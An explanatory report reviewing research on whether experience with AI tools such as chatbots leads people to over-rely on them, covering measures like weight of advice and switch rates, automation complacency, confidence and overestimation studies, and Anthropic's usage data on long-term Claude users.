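# Does experience with AI tools make people rely on them too much?

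## What reliance, anchoring and experience mean, and how they are measured

AI tools such as chatbots, coding assistants and diagnostic programs produce text, numbers and recommendations, and users decide what to keep, change or discard. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study how people make these decisions. One question is whether months or years of using AI tools lead people to accept more of the output than newcomers do, and whether their work suffers as a result.

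Suppose two people at a small charity each ask a chatbot for a one-page report to a donor and get the same draft. It reads well, but it gives the number of families the charity helped as 4,200 instead of 2,400. One of them, who first used a chatbot last week, rewrites most of the page and notices the wrong number as she does so. Her colleague, who uses a chatbot every day, changes a few words in his draft and sends it with the error.

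We can't tell from how much of the draft he kept whether daily use has made him careless. He may have been careless before he ever used a chatbot, or busier that afternoon, or less familiar with the charity's figures. And if he had corrected the one number and left everything else alone, he would have kept nearly the same amount of the draft and done the job as well as she did, in less time.

### Reliance, trust and anchoring

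Reliance means acting on an AI tool's output, a behaviour that an observer can watch or a computer can log. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, which they take from social psychology, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

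Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and intending to rely on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. If daily users express more trust than newcomers in a survey, that is therefore only modest evidence that they rely on AI more, and no evidence that they rely on it too much.

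Saying that people rely on AI "too much" requires a standard. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or worse than what the person would have produced alone. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, or better than what the person would have produced alone. Lee and See call these "misuse" and "disuse", which are older terms. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The definitions include the comparison with unaided work because an imperfect tool can still be better than the person using it. One person can make both mistakes on a single page. The newcomer at the charity avoided over-reliance on the number, but if she replaced a clear paragraph with a muddled one of her own, she under-relied on the rest.

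Anchoring is a mental process in which people end up close to a value or text they saw first because they adjust too little away from it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025), a blog post by an economist, describes the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. People who saw 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45 percent, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

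Unlike the wheel, an AI recommendation usually carries some information, so following it can be sensible. Anchoring and over-reliance can also occur separately. Anchoring on a draft that happens to be good does no harm, and people can over-rely without anchoring if they simply let the AI decide. Collins criticises an experiment on predicting students' grades for not separating the two, because the only visible sign of "adjustment" was disagreement with the AI. A participant who tried to adjust but stopped too early would look the same as one who deferred to the AI unless something was clearly wrong.

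### Answer, advice, answer again

To measure how advice affects a person, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. In the usual experiment, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge–advisor system, to study advice between people. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before and after the advice. Four, some of them parts of larger projects, showed the advice from the start, so there was no first answer to compare with.

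When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 145. They moved 45 of the 60 between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they went past it.

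Whether the move improved the estimate depends on the true value, which is not in the formula. If the true value is 150, the move cuts the error from 50 to 5. If it is 110, the move raises the error from 10 to 35. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. A higher weight among experienced users therefore shows that they move further toward the advice, but researchers also need the right answers to tell whether those users over-rely on it.

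The ratio has technical weaknesses too. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it runs wild when the two are close: with a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103, the weight is 3. Researchers patch this in different ways. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) keeps only rounds in which advice and first estimate lie at least five units apart, and cuts every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. Some studies use a variant that takes absolute distances and so cannot leave that range, but the variant loses the direction of the move. A person who recoils from advice of 160 and drops from 100 to 50 has a weight of −0.83 on the ordinary formula and +0.31 on the variant, the same as someone who accepted the advice in part. (A reader who compares papers should also check the formula itself, since the appendix to Raees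 and Papangelis's review prints it upside down.)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice, although moving about halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is independent and well-meant. General practitioners who used an AI tool to assess cancer risk moved about 54 percent of the way.

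Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then asked them again two weeks later with an AI estimate on view. The AI's figure influenced the second answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did, which the researchers interpreted as moderate anchoring. The same data could support two very different headlines. With the AI, the experts came closer to the truth on average, but in about 7 percent of the assisted judgments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI figure. An answer counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent, a threshold for DNA sequencing, as the true value. The two-week gap makes anchoring on the AI's number more plausible, because that number was fresher in the experts' minds than their own earlier estimate. If advice follows at once,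 the first number in the participant's mind is their own, and a *small* move towards the advice could equally be anchoring on that number.

### Right advice and wrong advice

When a task offers a choice between categories, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, the natural measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing advice that differs from it. The switch rate leaves out cases where the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An overall agreement rate includes these cases, so it can be high merely because the person and the AI are both good at the task.

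The switch rate shares the blind spot of the weight of advice, and the remedy is to sort the disagreements by who was right. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme with four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to AI | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to AI | Correct AI reliance |
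| Wrong | Right | Keeps own | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

Two rates measure whether people rely on advice appropriately. The first is how often they accept correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and the second is how often they reject wrong advice when their first answer was right. A person who relied on advice exactly when they should would score 100 percent on both.

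Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI disagrees with each of them 40 times and is right in 20 of those disagreements. Anna switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 2 of the 20 where it is wrong. Ben switches in 10 of each. Both have a switch rate of 50 percent, but Anna ends up right in 36 of the 40 disputed cases and Ben in 20, no better than chance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from large language models (the systems behind chatbots), measures this difference by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio is 9 for Anna and 1 for Ben.

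"The rate of over-reliance" can mean several things, depending on what a researcher divides by. Anna's two bad switches are 10 percent of the cases in which she was right and the AI wrong, 5 percent of all disagreements and 2 percent of all questions. The 7 percent among the pathologists is a share of all assisted judgments, so it would be higher if Rosbach and colleagues had divided only by the cases in which an expert was right and the AI wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the person and the AI can both be wrong. The four-outcome scheme leaves such cases out, while *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts following wrong advice on its multiple-choice task as over-reliance even when the person's first answer was also wrong.

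An overall rate of appropriate reliance does not show how people respond when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

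### Writing and other open-ended work

None of these measures fits the charity's report very well. A person can accept only part of a draft, for example by keeping its order of points but changing the wording, or by keeping the wording but correcting a fact, and several quite different final versions may be equally good. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that for personal and moral advice there may be no correct answer. Raees and Papangelis list output from generative AI (systems that produce text or images) among the gaps in current measurement, because researchers have mostly built and tested their metrics on classification tasks with a known answer.

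One substitute is usage metrics from a tool's logs, such as the acceptance rate, the number of turns in a conversation or the share of AI text that a person keeps. These metrics are easy to collect and cover real work, but they only show what people do, not why or how well they do it. Another is to compare the finished text with the AI's suggestion.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried the second approach with 47 people recruited online, after excluding seven others for using outside tools. The participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a man waits for an old friend who turns out to be a policeman. They then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The analytical task asked whether the man was wise to wait, and its suggestion was a complete answer. The creative task asked for the final scene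 from the policeman's point of view, and its suggestion was only a five-point outline.

Two people's responses to the same story will overlap even if neither person has seen an AI's text. Welzel and Vincent therefore compared every response with the AI suggestion for its task, and used the scores of people who never saw the suggestion as the baseline. They scored four kinds of overlap. The shared-words score is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The structural score compares words together with their grammatical classes. The meaning score comes from a language model, and the tone score compares how positive, negative or neutral the sentences are.

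| Overlap with the AI suggestion | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

All four averages rose, but the rise in meaning was not statistically significant and the rise in shared words was right at the usual threshold. People who had seen no suggestion already scored 0.642 on meaning, so a high score alone would have been weak evidence of influence. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where shared words rose from 0.104 to 0.128 and tone from 0.070 to 0.147. In the creative task, only tone rose significantly. A complete answer may influence writers more than an outline does, but the two tasks differed in kind as well as in the form of help, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. When asked, 37 of the 47 said they had used the suggestion. Of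 these, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase.

Welzel and Vincent measured "adoption", which they define as incorporating AI output into one's own text, and they reserve "over-reliance" for cases where someone has shown harm. This distinction suits their study, because they checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no planted errors to accept, and they did not grade the finished texts. In their view, adoption becomes a concern when writers do not realise how far the AI has shaped their text, when it defeats the purpose of the task (as in a school essay meant to train reasoning), or when the text no longer represents what its author thinks. Any finding that frequent users keep more AI text should likewise be treated as a finding about adoption unless someone has checked the work.

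### What counts as experience

Studies use the word "experience" for at least four different things, and a result about one does not carry over to another.

This report is mainly about tool experience, meaning how long or how often someone has used AI tools. A person who has asked a chatbot one question a month for three years is experienced by length of use but close to a beginner by frequency. Researchers mostly record people's skill with AI systems through a single self-report, according to Raees and Papangelis. Comparisons between light and heavy users are also subject to selection, a difference between groups that comes from who joins or stays in them rather than from the effect of being in them. People who find chatbots useless tend to stop using them, so those who remain would look more accepting than newcomers even if months of use had changed nobody.

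AI literacy is knowledge of how AI tools work and fail. Some studies test this knowledge, but more ask people to rate their own. It doesn't necessarily grow with use. Someone can use a chatbot every day without learning that it may invent sources, and people who know this well may rarely use one.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the task, such as medicine or accounting. Rosbach and colleagues asked the pathologists how many years they had worked in the field, in four bands from under five to over fifteen, and found that the more experienced ones relied less on the AI. This finding is about experience in pathology, not experience with AI. At the charity, whoever had compiled the figures would probably have spotted the 4,200 at once, however much they had used chatbots.

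The last kind of experience is exposure within one session, which experimenters can control. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and tracked their answers trial by trial. People could learn to rely on the AI more appropriately over the trials when it had been trained on balanced data, but training it on too many dengue cases disrupted their learning. Researchers can also make practice misleading on purpose. In the student-grades experiment that Collins discusses, they told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice rounds to match, then lowered its accuracy to 58 percent in the test.

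The careful measures of reliance come mostly from short sessions with an unfamiliar program, which are a poor guide to how people rely on a tool after a year of daily use. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which studied lay people or online crowd workers, and found little research on how reliance develops over time.

People's opinion of their own skill may also affect how much they rely on AI. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with low ability at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Researchers still dispute how much of that gap is psychological and how much is a statistical artefact. *Knowing About Knowing*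 (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied 249 people who solved logic problems with AI advice, and found that those who overrated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. These people were overconfident in their own reasoning, and overconfidence in one's ability to handle an AI tool could well have the opposite effect.

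## The view that experience makes people rely too much

The case for this view starts from the fact that AI tools are usually right. Someone who uses a tool every day sees it succeed again and again and comes to trust it. Checking then feels like wasted effort, so the person checks less, and the tool's occasional mistakes end up in the finished work. Even a diligent user could come to check less. If the man at the charity compared his first thirty drafts with the accounts, line by line, and found nothing wrong, it would be natural for him to skim the thirty-first.

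By this reasoning, a better tool can lead to worse work. Suppose a chatbot puts a wrong figure in 10 of every 100 drafts, and a wary newcomer checks 90 of the 100 and catches every mistake in the drafts she checks. If the mistakes are spread evenly, one wrong figure reaches the donors. Now suppose an improved chatbot gets only 4 drafts in 100 wrong, but her colleague has learned how good it is and checks only 50. Two wrong figures reach the donors. He also does 40 fewer checks, and whether that is worth one extra mistake depends on how much a mistake harms the charity.

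To support the view, researchers would have to show that using AI tools makes people rely on them more, and that heavier users then accept more *wrong* output, not just more output. Experiments support some steps of this argument, but for others there is only correlational evidence or very little evidence at all.

### Complacency among operators of automated systems

Psychologists developed the argument by studying cockpits and other automated systems, long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two failures that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. Automation bias means relying on a decision aid instead of examining the evidence oneself, which leads to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an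 error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous dose because the software raised no alarm, and an error of commission if she changes a correct dose because the software wrongly flagged it.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency more by attention than by trust. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. People then shift their attention away from the automated task because it seems to run without them. On this account, a daily chatbot user might check a draft quite carefully on a free afternoon but accept one with little checking on a day with four deadlines.

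The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings count against the idea that people outgrow the problem. They do not establish that experience makes it worse, because the review concluded only that both groups are affected, not that experts are affected more. "Expert" in this kind of research also tends to mean someone skilled at the job, such as a trained pilot, rather than someone experienced with the automation, although a working pilot will usually have spent years with the equipment too.

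Monitoring an alarm panel is also very different from using a chatbot. An operator has to notice a rare failure in a machine that runs by itself, whereas a chatbot user has asked for a text and has to read it anyway, which gives them a chance to spot a mistake each time. The older findings make the argument plausible for chatbots, but researchers still have to test it on chatbot users.

### Confidence rises after advice

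*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested whether taking a chatbot's advice changes what people think of the chatbot. The researchers asked Americans on an online research platform to plan four events: a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The researchers had generated the advice beforehand with GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, so that participants' skill at writing prompts would not affect the results.

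In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice. Those who asked were more confident in the AI afterward, but people who already thought well of it were also more likely to ask. The researchers removed this problem in the second experiment by randomly assigning 300 people either to see advice on the second and third events or to see none. Among people with similar ratings beforehand, those who saw advice ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI. Because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the difference.

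So there is experimental evidence that exposure to an AI tool raises confidence in it, but not that the tool's reliability does. Participants' confidence rose even though they had no track record to learn from, since nobody marked their plans as they went along, and the researchers had deliberately cut three important steps out of each piece of advice. If anything, this is more worrying than the original argument, in which users come to trust a tool because it has been right.

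But the rise did not clearly last. Everyone planned the fourth event without advice and rated their confidence in the AI before starting. People who had just seen advice on two events had not gained detectably more confidence than people who had seen none, though the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.068) that a small lasting effect remains possible. These experiments did not show trust building up from one task to the next, but it could still build up over months of use.

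Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that AI advice boosts people's confidence in *themselves*, but their figures support this less well. Participants with average self-confidence beforehand ended up equally confident with and without advice (p = 0.999). Confidence before the task predicted confidence after it less strongly for people who saw advice (slope 0.68) than for people who did not (0.79). Together, these results mean that advice raised the confidence of people who had been unsure of themselves and lowered that of people who had been sure, compared with similar people who worked alone. Participants whose plans stayed closer to the advice did rate themselves higher afterwards, but the researchers had not assigned them to copy it.

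The first experiment shows how much letting people choose whether to take advice can distort such comparisons. In that experiment, self-confidence rose more among people who declined advice, the opposite of what the researchers report from the second. Comparing people who like using AI with people who avoid it carries the same risk.

### Who notices what the advice leaves out

Colombatto and colleagues removed important steps from the advice for each event, one in the first experiment and three in the second, to see whether mistakes pass into people's work. They then had ChatGPT score each finished plan on whether it included the removed steps and on how many of the steps in a model answer it contained.

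| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: plans that included the removed step | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| First experiment: share of the model answer covered | 27.4% | 55.0% |
| Second experiment: removed steps included | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Second experiment: share of the model answer covered | 43.5% | 55.5% |

People who saw incomplete advice were less likely to supply what it lacked. The second experiment randomly assigned who saw the advice, so it directly supports the last part of the argument, that a tool's errors end up in its users' work. But the same people wrote fuller plans overall. Although they relied too much on the advice where it had a gap, they did better on much of the rest than they would have alone.

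The researchers interpret the gap as a failure to check the output thoroughly. That may be right, but people who plan a dinner party from scratch aren't checking anything either; they include a step only if they think of it. Anchoring would produce the same figures, because someone who starts from a list of steps may stay close to it without deciding to trust it.

In these experiments, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that trust leads to less checking. Confidence in the AI did not predict whether a person included the removed steps in either experiment (p = 0.845 and p = 0.734). Seeing the advice affected whether people included the steps, whatever they thought of the AI. Colombatto and colleagues caution that few participants included the missing step in the first experiment, so the measure may have been too coarse to detect an effect of confidence.

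In the first experiment, confidence in the AI did predict whether people asked for advice. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with about five times the odds of asking. Among people who had received the advice, the same rise was associated with plans that were only 0.02 closer to it, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Both results are correlations.

### Do frequent users copy more?

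The discussion so far has covered trust and advice, but not experience. To study experience, it is useful to compare people who have used AI to different degrees and are all given the same suggestions. There are few direct tests of this kind, but the first experiment by Colombatto and colleagues includes a small one. At the end, participants reported how often they used generative AI, from less than once a month to more than once a day. Those who used it more often submitted plans closer to the advice.

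The correlation was 0.16, so frequency of use accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in how closely people followed the advice. This was one of many secondary analyses, and the result is fragile (p = 0.033). The researchers ran two tests on frequency of use, and correcting for just those two would make the result statistically non-significant by the usual threshold. In the other test, frequent users were no more likely than others to *ask* for advice (r = 0.06). The researchers found this surprising and suggest that some participants had never thought of using AI to plan an event.

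The study also measures adoption of advice rather than over-reliance on it. In this task, a person who kept more of the advice would probably have produced more complete work but missed more of the removed steps. The view predicts that frequent users miss more of these steps than newcomers do. The analysis of usage habits does not test this prediction because it covers only requests for advice and similarity to it.

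Selection could also explain the correlation. People who dislike writing may take up chatbots for that reason, in which case they would have copied just as much on their first day. A correlation between chatbot use and trust has the same weakness, because people who trust chatbots have more reason to use them.

### AI literacy and overestimated scores

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found a weak link between knowing more about how AI tools work and judging one's own performance with them less accurately, though such knowledge might be expected to protect people from relying on AI too much. The study gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, with ChatGPT open alongside. Participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem. At the end, they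 estimated how many problems they had solved.

Participants may have had no reason to judge themselves carefully, so in a second study the researchers promised a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate. They also added a group that worked without AI.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
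| Second study, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half points, and the bonus did not make people's estimates accurate. But people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as those who used ChatGPT. So the second study is no evidence that using ChatGPT made people more overconfident, at least in raw points.

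Fernandes and colleagues argue that AI changed the pattern of overestimation. They compared their first group with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in earlier research, and fitted a statistical model of bias (a general tendency to guess too high) and noise (how poorly people can tell their own skill). In the model, the Dunning–Kruger effect requires a positive bias and a noise value above 1. Noise was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it, so the effect disappeared. Bias was higher with AI, at 0.45 against 0.23.

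Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, summarises this as low and high performers overestimating their scores by similar amounts. In the raw figures from the first study, however, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7. In the model, this difference comes from the general bias and the 20-point ceiling, and no longer from weaker performers being worse judges of themselves.

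The result on AI literacy comes from a 31-item questionnaire in which participants rated themselves in three areas after doing the problems. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21, or about 4 percent of the variation. The correlations for critical appraisal (the ability to judge AI output) and practical application were 0.10 and 0.05, and neither was statistically significant. Practical application is the area closest to tool experience, so this study offers no real evidence that people who had used AI more judged their own performance less accurately.

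The researchers call the correlations small and advise caution, but coverage of the study has made the finding sound stronger. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Helsinki research institute, quotes co-author Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which suggests that one causes the other. RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) adds that the link appeared in both studies. Even if it did, the link could arise without AI knowledge making people overconfident. People who tend to think well of themselves will rate themselves highly on a literacy questionnaire and also guess a high score. And because the questionnaire came last, people who believed they had just done well with ChatGPT may have rated their knowledge of AI more generously.

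### Overconfidence is not over-reliance

Two people could hand in identical answers to the 20 problems, with 13 right. If one guesses that she got 13 and the other guesses 17, only the second is overconfident, even though they have relied on ChatGPT in exactly the same way.

The law-school studies can't separate good reliance from bad, because participants did not answer each problem alone before they consulted ChatGPT. The average scores do give a hint. ChatGPT working by itself averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people who used it. A person who had accepted every answer of that quality would therefore have beaten the average participant by about two-thirds of a point. Some participants must have corrected ChatGPT's mistakes, and 55 percent of them did outscore it, but on balance people lost points by departing from its answers. (They may also have written worse prompts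 than the researchers did, which would lower the quality of the answers they got.)

Participants' descriptions of their methods fit this. Fernandes and colleagues classed 145 of the 246 participants as having high trust in ChatGPT, which usually meant pasting in the question and taking the answer. This group averaged 13.0 points. Another 53 said they worked out their own answer and used ChatGPT to verify it, and they averaged 10.5. These figures are rough, because the averages for the four groups combine to about 12.5, while the reported average for everyone is 12.98. Still, on these problems the cautious approach looks more like under-reliance than a defence against error.

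Overconfidence could still lead to over-reliance, because people who believe they have three mistakes in a set of 20 answers have less reason to check them than people who know they have seven. Participants were also poor at telling which answers were wrong, so their confidence would give them little help in deciding which ones to check. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the correct one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

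But overconfidence can also go with under-reliance, as it did in the study by He and colleagues. Reliance presumably depends on whether people credit a good result to themselves or to the tool, and a single estimate of a joint score does not separate the two.

The size of the overestimate also depends on the tool. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that got about a third of the problems wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model has since answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied every answer from a model that good and guessed that they had scored 17 out of 20 would be underestimating their score. Better tools could therefore eliminate this kind of overconfidence on the same problems, while giving people even less practice at noticing the rare wrong answer.

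### Using AI leads to using it again

Those who argue that over-reliance grows with experience assume that people who find a tool useful will use it more. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people may use it more even when it isn't useful. They studied tasks that barely need a chatbot, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, along with slightly harder versions. People expected AI to save them about 56 seconds per task. It saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference that chance could explain, and on the easy versions it slowed them down by 10 seconds, largely because writing a prompt took so long.

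Unfamiliarity with AI might explain the mistake, in which case using AI should correct it. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned 592 people to three groups. One group had to do two tasks with a chatbot, another had to do two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 percent of these easy tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for people who had started alone. Starting alone did not reduce chatbot use relative to the control group, so the difference seems to be due to early AI use. People who had started with the chatbot were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although participants who chose the chatbot for the easy tasks took about 7 seconds longer. People who had started with the chatbot and people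 who had started alone did not differ measurably in how much effort they thought AI saves.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI distorts people's sense of how much time it saves, which leads them to use it more. Random assignment makes the first pass through that loop convincing, but more use is not necessarily over-reliance. A person who asks a chatbot for 27 plus 56 and gets 83 has wasted a few seconds but accepted a correct answer. The researchers also counted anyone who entered a prompt as having used AI, even if only to confirm an answer or out of curiosity about the reply. A test of over-reliance would need tasks on which the chatbot is sometimes wrong.

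There are also simpler explanations for the jump from 27.7 to 44.5 percent. The researchers suggest it could reflect inertia, since people often keep using the method they have just used. Participants who had been made to use the chatbot had also learned where to type and how it responded, and they may have taken the instruction to use it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. None of these effects would need to last until the next day to explain the jump.

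### From minutes to months

In a short experiment, researchers can randomly choose who sees AI advice, so selection can't explain later differences between the groups, as it can in surveys of experienced users. Such experiments have shown that advice can raise confidence in an AI, that incomplete advice can leave gaps in people's work, and that using a chatbot on one task can lead people to use it on the next. But researchers can't easily assign one group to a year of daily use and another to a year without AI.

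But a year of use may affect people differently from a single session. Most participants in these experiments were not new to AI. Two-thirds of those in the first event-planning experiment had used generative AI before, so the session added only a few minutes to their experience. If people change mainly in their first weeks of using AI, these experiments could miss most of the change. But if the effect wears off between sessions, as confidence in the AI may have done by the fourth event, adding up the small rises from many sessions would greatly overstate the change over a year.

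Longer use also has consequences that an online experiment leaves out. A research participant never hears that her camping plan had no first-aid kit, but a donor may well write back about the 4,200 families, and the man at the charity might then check every figure for months. If nobody notices the error, he will count that draft as another success and trust the tool more because of it. Which of these happens more often depends on how visible mistakes are in a person's work, and it can't be learned from an experiment without feedback.

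Studies that last weeks come closer to testing this view. In a four-week study described by the MIT Media Lab, people became worse at spotting fake news on their own after using AI help. The drop appeared over the weeks, not in the first session. This finding concerns people's skill without the AI, not their reliance on it, but it does show that the first session can be a poor guide to the fourth week. The decline would also have been hard to predict, because the same people did better while they had the AI's help.

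## The view that experience teaches people to use AI well

People who use a chatbot every day also get practice at using it. Someone who regularly asks for drafts sees which requests produce a usable page and which produce padding, and learns to supply the facts that the chatbot would otherwise make up. A charity worker who once had to apologise to a donor for a wrong figure may now paste the accounts into his request and check the numbers first. Economists call this learning by doing, which means getting better at a job by doing it rather than by being taught.

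On this view, experienced users may well accept more of a tool's output, but for good reasons. They ask clearly for things the tool does well, so more of the output is right. Suppose a newcomer's vague requests lead to a wrong figure in 10 of 100 drafts for donors, and she catches 9. Her experienced colleague gives the tool the accounts, so only 2 of his 100 drafts contain a wrong figure, and he catches one by checking half the drafts. Each of them sends donors one wrong figure, but he does much less checking.

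If the view is right, experienced users should also accept right output more often and wrong output less often than newcomers do. Practice should make a user less like Ben, who followed right and wrong advice equally often, and more like Anna, who followed right advice nine times as often as wrong advice. The main evidence for the view covers far more people than any experiment on reliance, but it doesn't measure how often they accept right or wrong output.

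### How long-term users work with Claude

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, compared newer and longer-term users in its report *Learning curves*. It sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, all dated 5 to 12 February 2026. To protect privacy, Claude classified the conversations and the researchers worked with the totals.

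Anthropic counted people who had signed up at least six months earlier as long-term users and everyone else as newer users. The results were similar with other definitions of a long-term user.

Account age is a rough measure of experience with AI tools because it doesn't reflect how often people use Claude or whether they have used other chatbots. Someone who used ChatGPT every day for three years and switched to Claude last week counts as new. The newer group was also unusual that week because Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in many first-time users.

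Claude sorted the conversations into five ways of working. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the previous report in the series, defines them. The shares below come from *Learning curves*, as reproduced in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

| Way of working | What the user does | Newer users | Long-term users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | 38.1% | 29.4% |
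| Feedback loop | Automates a task and gives feedback as needed | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Refines the work together with Claude | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on their own work | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | 21.3% | 24.7% |

Long-term users handed over whole tasks less often and revised more. One would expect the opposite if people gradually stopped paying attention to what Claude produces. The result also went against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that experienced users might automate more.

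But the two groups in the table wanted different things. Work made up 48.9 percent of long-term users' conversations, against 41.6 percent of newer users'. The requests that came from the oldest accounts on average included revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while those from the newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores. A haiku rarely needs much revision, so some of the difference in working style may reflect the tasks.

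Some of this pattern may also reflect which tools people use to delegate. In its next Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks by itself. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. If long-term users use Claude Code for the jobs they want to delegate, their remaining chats will look collaborative even if they delegate more overall.

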